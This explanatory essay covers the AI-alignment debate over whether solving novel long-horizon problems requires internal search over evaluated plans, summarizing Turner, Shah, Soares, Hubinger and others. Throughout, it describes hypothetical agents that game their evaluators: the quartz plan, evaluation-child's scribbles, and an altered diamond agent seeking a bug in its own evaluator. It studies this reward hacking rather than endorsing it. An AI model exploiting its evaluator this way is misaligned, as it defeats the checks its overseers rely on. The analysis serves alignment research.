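# Whether solving novel long-horizon problems requires internal search over evaluated plans

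## What the dispute is about

Planning means working out a course of action before carrying it out. On a common account, an agent (any system that chooses actions, whether a person, a robot or a program) does this by thinking of several things it could do and picking the one that looks best. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether every capable agent has to work this way. The question matters to them because picking the best plan requires a test of what makes a plan good, and any test that people write or train will probably contain mistakes. An agent that searches enough plans for the highest score may choose one that scores well only because of a mistake in the test. If capable agents don't need this kind of search, designers can avoid the danger by building agents that work differently. Otherwise, they have to find ways to limit it.

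### The parts of a planner

Suppose someone asks an agent to make as many diamonds as it can within a year. The agent has some money, a workshop and an internet connection. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a description of one, that the agent considers before acting, such as "buy a high-pressure press, load it with graphite and run it every day until December".

A textbook planner has four parts. The *generator* produces candidate plans, like the one about the press. The *world model* predicts what would happen if the agent carried out a plan, for example, that the press would arrive in March, break down twice and yield about 400 diamonds. The *evaluator* scores that prediction, here by the number of diamonds. The *choice rule* picks the plan the agent acts on, usually the one with the highest score.

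Suppose the generator produces three plans. Using the press scores 400, growing diamonds from a carbon-rich gas scores 650, and buying a truckload of clear quartz to cut into gems scores 90,000. The quartz plan scores so high because the evaluator identifies diamonds by their being hard, clear and shiny. The choice rule picks the quartz, and every part except the evaluator has worked correctly. A plan that scores high because of a flaw in the evaluator, and not because it is good, is an *adversarial input*. The world model can also cause a wrong score, for example by predicting that a cheap press will run all year without a fault. The choice rule receives only the final score, so it can't detect either kind of error.

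In a hand-written chess program, these parts are separate pieces of code. In a brain or a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on numerical weights that training adjusts), they may not exist separately, so the definition used here applies however the system is laid out. *Search over evaluated plans* means generating several candidates, whole or partial, scoring them, and using the scores to choose which one to keep. The number of candidates an agent scores before choosing is its *search breadth*. An agent that builds one plan piece by piece is searching if it scores several possible next pieces each time, but an agent that thinks of a single plan and carries it out is not, however long or clever the plan.

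### How many plans there are

The *plan space* is the set of all plans an agent could in principle consider. It grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 options at each of 12 steps, there are 10^12 plans. A computer that scored a million plans per second would take about twelve days to score them all. With 20 steps, it would take around three million years. A thousand such computers working in parallel could handle only three more steps in the same time. Ten options per step is also very few. An agent whose single action can be a paragraph of English has more than 10^12 options at its first step.

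Most of these plans are useless. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024), a report on AI systems that could automate large scientific projects, defines a hard task partly as one that takes many actions and in which only a relatively tiny set of action sequences succeeds. If a thousand of the 10^12 plans worked, an agent drawing plans uniformly at random would hit a working one once in a billion tries. A useful generator therefore has to favor some plans before any are evaluated. The probability with which it produces each plan at that stage is its *proposal prior*.

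*Argmax* is the choice rule that takes the candidate with the highest score. If P is the plan space, W the world model and E the evaluator, argmax over the whole plan space picks the plan p in P for which E(W(p)) is largest. The arithmetic shows why no physical agent does this for a real task. Theorists use it as an idealization, and the best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. An agent can also take the argmax of a much smaller set, such as the three diamond plans above. The name and formula are the same, but this agent will consider the quartz plan only if its generator happens to produce it, whereas a search over the whole space is certain to include it, along with every stranger plan that the evaluator would overrate.

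### Scoring in training and scoring in thought

A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions. Every agent has one in this sense, including agents that plan, because an outside observer sees only situations going in and actions coming out. The dispute is about how the agent gets from the situation to the action. An agent may arrive at "raise the pressure" by comparing forty possible next moves, or it may produce that action at once, as an experienced press operator does, because training built in the response. An *amortized policy* is a learned mapping for which training has already done the work that a search would do at decision time.

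Scores can come in at two places, and people in this debate have sometimes talked past each other because of it.

During training, the score comes from outside the agent. The designers let the agent act, count the diamonds at the end of the day, and run an algorithm that adjusts the agent's weights so that whatever it did before a high count becomes more likely. The agent doesn't need to know that the count exists. An agent may also imagine a plan, predict its results and score them itself. An agent can have either kind of scoring without the other. A system that went through millions of scored training runs may end up with many good habits but no internal evaluator, while a hand-written chess program scores millions of positions during a game without any training.

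Scoring plans in thought is also different from wanting the score. Suppose designers use a camera above a sorting table to count diamonds, and train two agents on that count. One agent comes to pursue diamonds, and the other comes to pursue a high reading from the camera. They usually do the same things, since making diamonds raises the reading. But if they consider holding a photograph of diamonds under the camera, only the agent that pursues readings will favor the plan, because it raises the reading without producing any diamonds. Both agents were trained on the same score, so the designers can't tell from the score alone which agent they have.

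### What "novel" and "long-horizon" mean

A problem is *novel* for an agent when none of the agent's stored solutions applies to it. Barnett and Gillen use the word for tasks that require a system to do things its initial training did not teach it. They admit that this is imprecise and give a rough scale. Copying training data is at the bottom, finding strategies for the board game Go that nobody has seen before is higher, and inventing special relativity from scratch is higher still.

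The diamond agent could meet problems anywhere on that scale. If a seal on the press leaks and the manual covers leaks, there is nothing new to solve. If the only supplier of the metal catalyst closes, the agent has to adapt its recipe to a different metal, but much of what it knows still applies. If the customer wants a stone larger than any known process can grow, very little of what it knows applies. Novelty also depends on the agent, so the leaking seal is a novel problem for one that has never come across the manual or anything like it.

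A problem is *long-horizon* when success can be judged only after many steps that depend on one another. Pressing a thousand diamonds by one recipe may take a year, but it isn't long-horizon, because the first stone shows whether the recipe works. Developing a new kind of press is long-horizon, because the agent has to find a design, raise money, order parts and rebuild after failed tests before producing a single stone. Barnett and Gillen's standard example is the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce the atomic bomb. They stress that part of such work can't run in parallel, because discoveries along the way change which later steps are needed.

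A plan in which every step must succeed is less likely to work the longer it gets. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, a 12-step plan succeeds about 28% of the time, and a 100-step plan roughly once in 38,000 attempts. An agent that does well on long problems must therefore either be extremely reliable at each step or be able to notice failures and work around them, and in practice it probably needs some of both.

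Problems that are both novel and long also tend to be what Barnett and Gillen call outcome-oriented, meaning that people can describe success but not the actions that lead to it. Someone who asks a cook for a cake without giving a recipe has specified an outcome and left the cook to work out the actions. A cure for cancer can only be requested this way, because nobody knows the steps. This is a large part of why it seems natural to put an evaluator inside the agent. If people can specify only the outcome, checking predicted outcomes looks like the obvious way to find the actions.

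Novelty and horizon length both come in degrees, so the strength of a claim about "novel long-horizon problems" depends on how much of each the speaker has in mind. Barnett and Gillen's argument is about projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and they accept that an AI system can write relatively simple, economically useful code without having the properties that worry them. An agent that handles a slightly unfamiliar one-hour task without any search is a counterexample to a sweeping version of the claim but may not be one to theirs.

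### The positions

In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), criticized two designs that recur in proposals for safe AI. In one, part of the system proposes plans to get the highest possible rating from another part. In the other, designers fix a rule that scores every outcome, and the agent picks the highest-scoring plan of all possible plans. Turner argued that both designs make the agent look for plans that fool the scoring, even when the goal is as simple as making diamonds. Any plan space of realistic size will contain such plans, for example one whose description manipulates a simulated human judge into giving it top marks. He attributed the problem to these designs rather than to alignment in general. An agent could care about diamonds, and plan accordingly, without being what he called a *grader-optimizer*,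 an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. He did not object to an agent that compares a handful of plans and chooses the one it likes best.

The reply is that strong planning brings the problem back whatever the designers intend. Its first premises come from Barnett and Gillen, who argue that a system that reliably overcomes new obstacles can't have memorized a strategy for each, because there could be arbitrarily many. It must work out strategies as the obstacles appear, which requires some way to recognize which actions lead to success. Turner's critics add that to work out a new strategy, an agent has to try possibilities in thought and prefer some to others, which amounts to ranking them with an evaluator. More capable agents would then consider more and stranger candidates, and so run into the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the highest-scored option to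 be overrated.

One answer to this is that an amortized policy can generalize, so a solution that was not memorized need not have been found by search. A network trained on thousands of simulated workshops might respond well to a fault that occurred in none of them, in a single pass and without comparing candidates. The two sides disagree about how far such a policy can generalize. It could very likely handle a new leak, but perhaps not a new kind of press.

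Another answer is that agents do score candidate plans but don't need to score very many. If an agent can split the 12-step problem into four independent three-step subproblems, it has 1,000 plans to consider for each, or 4,000 in total, instead of 10^12. This saving depends on the best solution to one subproblem not spoiling another, and on the agent having some way to find the right split. Problems differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

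Turner answers that an agent's values affect which plans it thinks of, as well as which plan it accepts. He uses *value*, or *shard*, to mean a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts. A *reflective agent* can predict and choose its own next steps of thought. If it values diamonds, it could foresee that searching bizarre plans for the highest score would leave it with fewer of them, so it would spend its time on better diamond presses. His critics doubt that this removes the difficulty. If only two or three plans come to the agent's mind, something has already selected them from an enormous space, and the critics ask why that selection should be less prone to error than an evaluator.

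## The argument that new plans must be generated and ranked

The reply to Turner is spread over essays and comment threads, and its supporters rarely write out every step. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. No stored solution fits a novel problem.
2. Plans that solve the problem are too rare in plan space for an agent to hit one by luck.
3. So the agent must produce candidates, and something must select among them.
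4. Whatever selects among them is an evaluator.
5. More capable agents select from more candidates, or select more strictly.
6. Every evaluator has errors.
7. So the more capable the agent, the more its choices exploit those errors.

Each step sounds reasonable alone, but the conclusion follows only if "select" and "evaluator" each keep the same meaning throughout, and a shift in meaning is easy to miss.

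### From rare plans to selection

Premise 1 is true by the definition of a novel problem, but an agent can still have a stored method for solving one. Suppose the diamond agent must set 50 valves on a new press, and the physics yields 50 linear equations in 50 unknowns. The agent has never seen these equations, and only one combination of settings satisfies them. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard algebra procedure, finds that combination by adding and subtracting equations until each contains a single unknown. The agent never proposes a setting and checks how good it is. In the discussion under his essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov gives this procedure as an example of solving a problem without evaluating any possibilities.

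So premises 1 and 2 can hold for a problem while premise 3 fails. A supporter could answer that somebody had to discover elimination, probably after trying things that didn't work. That seems right, but it means the selection happened in the past, outside the agent that now uses the method.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), measure in bits how much selection a problem requires. Each bit halves the space of possibilities. If a thousand plans out of 10^12 work, an agent needs about 30 bits to narrow the space to those thousand. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests asking where those bits come from.

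Premise 2 shows that something must supply 30 bits, but it doesn't show what, and the bits can come from several places. For example, if training has shaped the generator so that one in eight of the plans it proposes works, the generator supplies about 27 of the bits, and scoring has to supply only three.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Turner at length, argues at this same general level. He says that however an AI system thinks, some process must have applied extremely strong selection to the plans it carries out, and that process can select for slightly the wrong thing. His example is a child whose mother tries to make him care about hard work. If the upbringing goes a little wrong, the child may come to care about challenges instead, enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Here the upbringing is the process that selects, and it selects for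 the wrong thing without the child fooling any evaluator.

In a dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a speaker called John makes a similar claim. He says that people wrongly place the problem in the AI that makes the decisions, when it lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search". The same difficulty would arise for an oracle, a system that only prints plans for people to follow, because something still has to find plans that are powerful and don't kill everyone.

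Turner complained, correctly, that arguments of this kind are vague about mechanism. The vagueness makes them hard to refute, but it also means they can't show that an agent contains an evaluator.

### Whether the selecting must happen at decision time

Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of when training would produce an agent that does its own searching. They imagine an environment with N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the agent's responses, but then it has to divide them among all N situations. Or it can spend some of them, f(x), on building an agent that does x bits of its own searching in whatever situation it meets. The total that goes into each situation is then

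(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should pick the x that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose training has 10,000 bits to allocate, and it takes 100 of them to produce one bit of search ability. With 10 situations, putting all the bits into tuning gives each situation 1,000 bits, while putting them all into search gives each only 100, so training should produce a set of good habits. With 1,000 situations, tuning gives each one only 10 bits, but search still gives 100 because the agent can reuse the same ability in every situation. The two options break even at 100 situations.

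A completely novel problem is the extreme case, because training has tuned nothing for it and only x is left. This is probably the best support for reading premise 3 as a claim about decision time. But the paper calls it a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and the result depends mostly on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy, so nothing the agent learns in one can help in another. Real faults in a workshop share a lot of physics, so practice on one leak helps with the next. The model therefore shows what would follow if learned habits didn't generalize at all, whereas defenders of amortized policies argue that they do generalize.

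The paper describes both tasks that don't need search and tasks that seem to. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. For chess, Go and shogi, the best programs at the time of the paper combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search through possible moves. The paper speculates that, given realistic limits on computation, a network trained directly to play good chess would have to learn something like that search internally.

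Their other argument is that training tends to favor simpler policies and that search is a compact way to store a complicated one. A chess program that looks ahead can be far shorter than a book of good openings and still arrive at many of the same moves. John Wentworth, who expects trained systems to learn a general-purpose search, thinks this preference for simplicity probably rules out policies made of many situation-specific habits, because they take up much more room.

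Vendrov replies that training doesn't favor short programs in the sense this argument needs. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does a job, however long it takes to run. By that measure, one of the best ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. That program is tiny, but sorting 20 different items with it would take more than 10^18 shuffles on average. Human programmers often do prefer short programs, because their own time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov suspects this is why search seems like the natural solution to them.

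Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, starts with a network that can do a fixed amount of arithmetic per answer, say 50 steps in a row, and looks for the weights that perform best within that limit. If the network uses some of those steps to score a candidate that it then rejects, it has fewer left for improving a direct response. So Vendrov thinks training may well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

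Search may not be compact in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. *Searching for Search* explains that information passes through each layer only once, so a network that needs its evaluator at five successive stages has to learn five copies of it. This limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs the same weights again for every word, with its earlier text as input, so it can repeat an evaluation as many times as needed. The objection is a good one against search inside a single quick response, but much weaker against systems that reason at length.

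Vendrov also allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, which have so few regularities that a network has no shortcuts to learn and loses little by searching. He lists this as a caveat, but it may matter more here, because a problem with few regularities that the agent could have learned in advance is much like a problem that is novel to the agent.

### What counts as an evaluation

The meaning shifts most in premise 4, with the word "evaluator". If an evaluator is anything that makes good plans more likely than bad ones, then a score used in training and a person's upbringing are both evaluators. Premise 7 needs a much narrower meaning, in which an evaluator is a part of the agent that scores candidate plans before the agent acts and can score some of them too high.

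Even an agent that steers toward a goal at every moment may lack a part that generates and ranks plans. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) divides what people call optimization into two groups. A selection process can try many options, get a score for each and output the best. A control process gets only one path. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which repeatedly senses where its target is and turns toward it until it hits. The missile may contain a simple model that tracks the target, but Demski supposes that it steers by fixed formulas and doesn't compare flight paths. He also counts thermostats as control processes, along with plants, which he describes as very complex thermostats.

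Much long-horizon work could in principle be done this way. The diamond agent might spend a year reading a temperature sensor and adjusting the heater, and make thousands of good stones without ever imagining an alternative. The bit count is also less objective for such an agent. The missile took one path, so how much selection it did depends on which other paths an observer counts as possible.

Demski writes that using search is the best way people know to build very powerful controllers, and he doesn't claim that control can replace it. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by searching. Search can also involve control. A good search has to decide which option to examine next, and deciding well is a control problem because the time spent on each option can't be recovered. Demski ends up unsure whether his two terms describe different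 kinds of processes or only different ways of analyzing them.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, one of the best-known essays on the supporters' side, Nate Soares (2023) claims that handling long tasks and having something like desires are "two sides of the same coin". He argues that any long project keeps meeting obstacles, so an agent will reach a distant target only if it turns back toward that target after each one. He says that an agent that does this reliably wants the outcome "in the behaviorist sense". Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. He adds that what the agent ends up wanting need not be what its designers trained it to pursue.

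Soares says he makes no claim about the agent's internal states. A very good controller would count as wanting things in his sense, so his essay doesn't by itself support premise 4. He does find it hard to imagine a skilled long-term planner without some fairly strong optimization inside it, but he offers this as an intuition.

The stronger of his two arguments, made in an earlier comment, is more directly about what happens inside the agent. A biologist can't write out a complete research plan in advance, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. The full plan would need a branch for every possible result, and to write it the biologist would have to work out new theories to explain results that never occur. A usable plan therefore has to include somebody who thinks about the results as they come in. This shows that some of the thinking has to happen during the research,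 but not that the thinking consists of scoring candidate plans.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the essay's use of "wanting". A system may be good at answering the question "Which action would maximize X?" without wanting X, and will help just as readily if a user asks about Y instead. Language models in 2023 could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, and a user could change what the models pursued by changing the prompt. The usual arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants, so Christiano thought that getting from the behaviorist sense to the dangerous one required switching definitions. He expected a system to want things mainly because it had earned high reward across many contexts, and saw no compelling reason to single out long tasks.

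But his reply doesn't remove the evaluator. To identify which action would yield the most diamonds, a system has to estimate what different actions would yield. If it does this by comparing candidates, the quartz plan can still rank highest, regardless of who asked the question or what the system's goals are.

Premise 4 can also be read in a way that makes it true of everything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has an objective if an objective can be a function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. An observer can similarly describe any function as a search by listing all its possible outputs as candidates, giving the actual output the top score, and saying that the function has found the maximum.

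But an evaluator that only records what the system does can't overrate a plan, so premise 6 is false of it. A score can be wrong only if it applies to plans the agent might reject and can differ from something outside itself, such as the real number of diamonds. Hubinger and colleagues avoid the trivial reading by defining an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. On that definition, premise 4 is a substantive claim that needs evidence. They admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

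### Whether more ability means more search

The computer scientist Wei Dai gave an argument from competition for premise 5 in a comment to Turner. He argued that an AI that doesn't take the argmax, or do its best to approximate it, will lose a fair fight against one that does. By a fair fight he meant something like economic competition between AIs starting with equal capabilities and resources. He therefore thought it would be better if alignment didn't require giving up argmax.

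Turner answered that this was "exactly backwards". An agent that searches every plan has to work to protect its evaluator from the bad plans it finds, and he thought it wiser to exclude large parts of the plan space from the search and use that effort elsewhere. Wei Dai asked whether such an agent wouldn't still be taking the argmax over the remaining plans. Turner thought "argmax" was a misleading label. He said he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that most of the work goes into determining which plans come to mind.

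Another commenter suggested softmax, a rule that picks higher-scoring options more often without always picking the top one. Wei Dai replied that if one option scores far higher than the rest, softmax will pick it almost every time. That seems correct, so softening the choice rule doesn't help much against an adversarial input with an enormous score, like the quartz plan.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating ability and search breadth as the same thing. Suppose one agent scores 1,000 candidate plans, each with a 1 in 500 chance of working, and another scores four, each with a 1 in 2 chance. If both can recognize a working plan, the first agent finds one about 86% of the time. The second agent is more capable despite searching far less, because it finds one about 94% of the time.

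Wei Dai's claim is more plausible when both agents have the same generator, because scoring more candidates then helps if the evaluator is accurate. But an agent that searches widely with a bad evaluator may buy quartz that the evaluator scored highly, and lose the competition because customers pay for diamonds. His argument therefore supports premise 5 best when the evaluator is accurate, which is when premise 6 matters least.

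### From imperfect evaluators to exploited errors

Hardly anyone in the debate denies premise 6. Turner is pretty sure that nobody will find a scoring rule that holds up against every possible plan. Shah agrees that an evaluator needn't be perfect, but he thinks it could be robust enough that the agent can't exploit the errors it has. The two claims are compatible, because an evaluator that would badly overrate a huge number of strange plans causes no trouble if it never receives any of them.

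Premise 7 therefore holds only if the generator produces at least one plan that the evaluator overrates by enough to outscore the good ones. Scoring the press 5% too high might lead the agent to a slightly worse choice, but the error in the quartz plan's score is more than a hundred times the score of the best real plan.

There is still good reason to expect the risk to grow with ability. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who reviewed Soares's essay, notes that people praise an AI for "out-of-the-box solutions" when they like its inventiveness and complain of "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way nobody intended, when they don't. A generator good enough to think of a new kind of press can probably also think of quartz. Byrnes found the essay obvious and meandering, and he doesn't think it shows that disaster is inevitable. For example, an AI could want both to finish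 a long project and to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first when the two conflict.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The weakest reading of "strong planning requires search" is that selection must have happened somewhere in the system's history. This follows from Premises 1 and 2 and the assumption that the agent succeeds too often for luck to explain it. Shah makes this point, and it is hard to deny. It also matters, because a training process can select for the wrong thing and leave the agent with bad habits or bad values. But it is equally true of an agent that runs Gauss-Jordan elimination and of a well-trained press operator, and it doesn't imply that either one has an internal evaluator to fool.

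A stronger reading is that the agent itself must select among candidates when it decides what to do. This reading needs premises 3 and 4, with "evaluator" meaning something that scores candidates in thought. Soares's biologist and the model from Hubinger and colleagues both make it plausible that training can't work everything out in advance when a problem is new enough. Neither shows that the agent must do the rest by scoring candidates, because direct methods and step-by-step control could cover some of it. How much depends on how novel the problem is, so this reading is better treated as a matter of degree. If it holds, premises 6 and 7 apply to whichever candidates the agent scores.

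On the strongest reading, a capable agent must take the argmax over the whole plan space, or get closer to it as it improves. Premises 1 to 4 don't support this claim, since an agent can satisfy all of them with four candidate plans. The claim depends on premise 5 in Wei Dai's form, and plan space is so large that any real agent could only approximate the argmax.

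## When an evaluation step becomes the thing optimized

Turner objects to agents that plan for the sake of a high score, but not to agents that score their plans in order to choose between them. Many readers of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), which he wrote with Garrett Baker, missed this distinction, so he added a clarification in December 2022. He wrote that grader-optimization means that "the grader's output is the main/only quantity being optimized by the actor", where the actor is the part of the system that comes up with plans. An agent can therefore use an evaluator constantly without being a grader-optimizer, as long as it uses the evaluator to pursue a goal other than a high score.

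Turner's example is a day out with his brother. If he thinks of five things they could do and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he has used an evaluator, but his goal is to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. These goals lead to different choices when a plan sounds wonderful only because thinking about it muddles his judgment. If he wanted to have fun, he would drop the plan once he noticed this, but a grader-optimizer would still gladly choose it.

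Rewarding an agent during training doesn't make it a grader-optimizer, since it may never come to want the score. Argmax over the whole plan space is a separate design, though Turner criticizes it too. A grader-optimizer doesn't have to break into whatever computes the score. The evaluator need not even exist, since an agent would qualify if all it wanted was a plan that Albert Einstein would have rated highly.

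The words "main/only" in the definition allow borderline cases. A student who wants to learn physics and also wants good marks is partly seeking an evaluator's output, and the definition sets no threshold for when that becomes the student's main goal.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner explains the danger with a parable. A boy has been goofing off at school, and his mother wants him to take his education seriously. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, he is what Turner calls *evaluation-child*. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he is *value-child*.

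Each day evaluation-child thinks of possible plans and evaluates them using a mental model of his mother. The model predicts each plan's consequences, gives one mark for hard work and another for good behavior, and adds them up. He carries out the plan with the highest total. Value-child predicts whether a plan will involve working hard, and discards it if it won't. At first both boys study, because studying is the easiest way to earn high marks.

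Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve spending time near the gym teacher. He works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. Once he is much cleverer, he figures out how the model computes its marks. He finds that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, it returns ten million, where a good day at school would get an eight or a nine. Marks are all he wants, so he has no reason to treat this as a mistake. Even if value-child were just as clever, he would have no reason to look for the scribbles, because writing them isn't hard work.

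Turner doesn't claim that value-child is safe. In the discussion under the essay, he warned that if you give value-child bad values, "he will kill you". Value-child can also misjudge a plan. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claimed only that value-child isn't trying to find plans like that.

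The parable treats the two boys unequally, though. Turner details how evaluation-child's target goes wrong, but assumes that the mother gave value-child exactly the values she meant to. One commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* observed that similar drawbacks appear when value-child is described in as much detail, because two children can generalize the same lesson differently. Shah's boy who came to love challenges is an example. Wei Dai asked how a mother would produce value-child. Turner suggested M&Ms and praise when the child is actually working. He said he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible, because some people do care about working hard. This is a fair reason to think value-child could exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could produce him reliably.

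Turner later wrote a speculative account of value-child's first morning at school. The child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that he will daydream about games in math class, which clashes with his new wish to work hard. He traces the prediction back to the conversation, so he asks a boy called Steven about problem 3 of the homework and starts walking away. He removes the cause of one bad prediction without listing and ranking ways to spend the morning. The story covers a decision that takes a few seconds, so it offers little evidence about inventing a new kind of press, but it describes a way of planning that involves very little comparison.

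### A value-driven planner in code

Turner also sketched a short program for a planner that cares about diamonds, while warning that it leaves a lot out. Going by the comments in his code, the agent is meant to work like this:

1. Start with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Predict its consequences with the world model and score them by the number of diamonds.
2. Ask the generator for five ways to modify the current plan.
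3. Take the modifications one at a time. Apply each to the current plan, predict the consequences of the new plan, and score them.
4. As soon as a new plan scores higher than the current one, make it the current plan and return to step 2.
5. If none of the five scores higher, carry out the current plan.

Step 3 of the printed code builds the new plan but mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old one. An agent running this code would compare the old plan's score with itself, never find an improvement, and never act.

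Suppose the diamond agent runs the intended version. Doing nothing yields 0 diamonds. The generator first suggests repainting the workshop, which also yields 0, so the agent rejects it. The next suggestion is to buy a press, which yields 400, so the agent accepts it, ignores the other three suggestions and asks for five new ones. Running the press at night as well brings the total to 520. If the agent finds eleven improvements in this way and then has a round with none, it has scored at most 61 plans, including the empty one, compared with the 10^12 plans in the 12-step problem described earlier.

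Programmers call this method hill climbing, because the agent accepts only changes that raise the plan's predicted total. It is also search over evaluated plans. So Turner's example of an agent that isn't a grader-optimizer contains an evaluator, and that evaluator can be wrong. If the generator suggests adding a truckload of quartz, the predicted total rises by 90,000 and the agent accepts. It won't remove the quartz later, because any plan without it scores far lower.

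Stopping at the first improvement and considering so few plans gives the agent some protection, but how much depends on which plans its generator tends to suggest. Turner also allows that carrying out a plan may involve a different search, for example through possible improvements to the agent's method of making diamonds, so the count could rise beyond 61.

### Whether the loop is a grader-optimizer

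The program surprised Shah. It looked to him like "a bog-standard consequentialist", meaning an ordinary agent that chooses actions for their predicted results. As far as he could see, the generator existed only to produce modifications that would score highly, and he asked why this didn't count as optimizing the evaluator's output. If it did count, Turner had described a grader-optimizer that might plausibly work; otherwise, Turner should be able to say what change would turn the program into one.

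The definition mattered to Shah because Turner was using it to argue against several proposals for safe AI. One is an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Shah said a useful definition would have to cover the systems these proposals might plausibly produce, exclude Turner's program, and imply a high chance of disaster for reasons that don't apply just as well to agents like value-child.

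Shah tried two definitions. The first was that an agent might be a grader-optimizer if its evaluator gives high scores to plans for tricking an evaluator. This excludes Turner's program, because a plan to trick the diamond-evaluator produces no diamonds and so scores badly. But it doesn't clearly cover approval-directed agents, whose overseer might well disapprove of tricks. The second was that an agent might be a grader-optimizer if its planner thinks explicitly about the evaluator and how to fool it. Shah saw that this would also include value-child, because Turner expects sensible agents to study the weaknesses of their own judgment in order to guard against them.

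Turner replied with the distinction between use and mention. Someone who says that Paris is in France uses the word "Paris", while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters mentions it. Similarly, a planner can use an evaluator to accept or reject plans about diamonds, or it can make plans about the evaluator. Turner had made much the same point in the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, where a commenter claimed that human brains more or less choose plans by optimizing an evaluator's output. He thought the commenter was confusing "the quotation and the referent". He expected that searching all possible plans for the one a person's values rated highest would produce garbage, and perhaps leave the person "twitching on the floor".

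Turner also compared the loop to gradient descent, in which each step reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Even if the only point of each step is to lower the loss, the whole process doesn't find the lowest loss available. As evidence he cited distillation, training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. Researchers had compared two language models with 1.4 billion weights each, one trained directly and the other distilled from a model with 7.1 billion. He argued that if direct training already found the best weights, distillation couldn't improve on it.

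Shah accepted most of these details but didn't see how they changed the conclusion. Turner is right that a series of small improvements can lead to a plan very different from the overall maximum, and that the evaluator scores far fewer strange plans along the way. But these differences come from how thoroughly the agent searches, and a hill climber could have a high score as its goal just as much as any other agent.

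The most useful example in the exchange changes one line of the program. The original evaluator scores a plan by how many diamonds the world model predicts it will produce. The altered evaluator scores it by what the world model predicts the agent's diamond-evaluator will output. If the generator proposes searching the diamond-evaluator for a bug that makes it output an enormous number, the original agent scores the plan at zero because it yields no diamonds, but the altered agent gives it an enormous score.

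Shah pointed out that the loop hasn't changed, so if the altered agent is more dangerous, the reason can't be that it searches harder. He wasn't sure that it had to be more dangerous. If the diamond-evaluator also examines the plan, and gives a low reading to anything that would let the agent trick or replace it later, the altered agent might go on making diamonds. The outcome would then depend entirely on how well the evaluator detects tricks. Turner replied that he should have mentioned a second change, because if an agent were trained to seek high readings, its generator would also produce different plans.

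Turner said he had "remained somewhat confused" about exactly where to draw the line, so he had relied on examples. He also suggested three descriptions of a grader-optimizer, though he didn't think any of them was good enough. In the first, it decides mainly on the basis of an evaluator's outputs and tries to make them as high as possible. In the second, its planning works against the evaluator. In the third, it makes plans about what the evaluator would say, rather than only using the evaluator to bid plans up or down.

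The wording about deciding on the basis of an evaluator's outputs seems to describe the diamond loop as well, which is Shah's complaint. The wording about what the evaluator would say fits the one-line change but has trouble with another case. Turner's definition covers both agents that want a physical reading at some future time and an agent that wants a plan to which its evaluator, treated as a mathematical function, assigns a high number. For the second kind of agent, scoring a plan is the same calculation as working out what the evaluator would say about it. An agent that wants diamonds and scores plans with the same function will get the same number for every plan. The two agents can differ only in which plans they search for, so nobody can tell them apart by examining the scoring step.

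### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to "simple graders, that are never updated". Such a grader scores plans only by their consequences and must handle an extremely large space of plans, including very strange ones. Byrnes agreed that optimizing its output was likely to fail catastrophically. He was less worried about a grader that keeps learning as the agent thinks of new kinds of plans and that can mark a plan down for seeming sketchy.

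Byrnes also questioned an advantage that Turner claimed for values. On Turner's account, a person's love of candy consists of thousands of small learned influences. One makes them grab candy when they see it, another sets getting candy as a goal when they are hungry, and another makes them salivate when they hear the word. Someone who lost the last of these would still love candy, so Turner argued that values can be imperfect without failing. Byrnes replied that an evaluator can be built the same way. It might compare a plan with a billion stored patterns, each with a grade attached, and take a weighted average of the grades. Removing a few patterns would hardly change the result.

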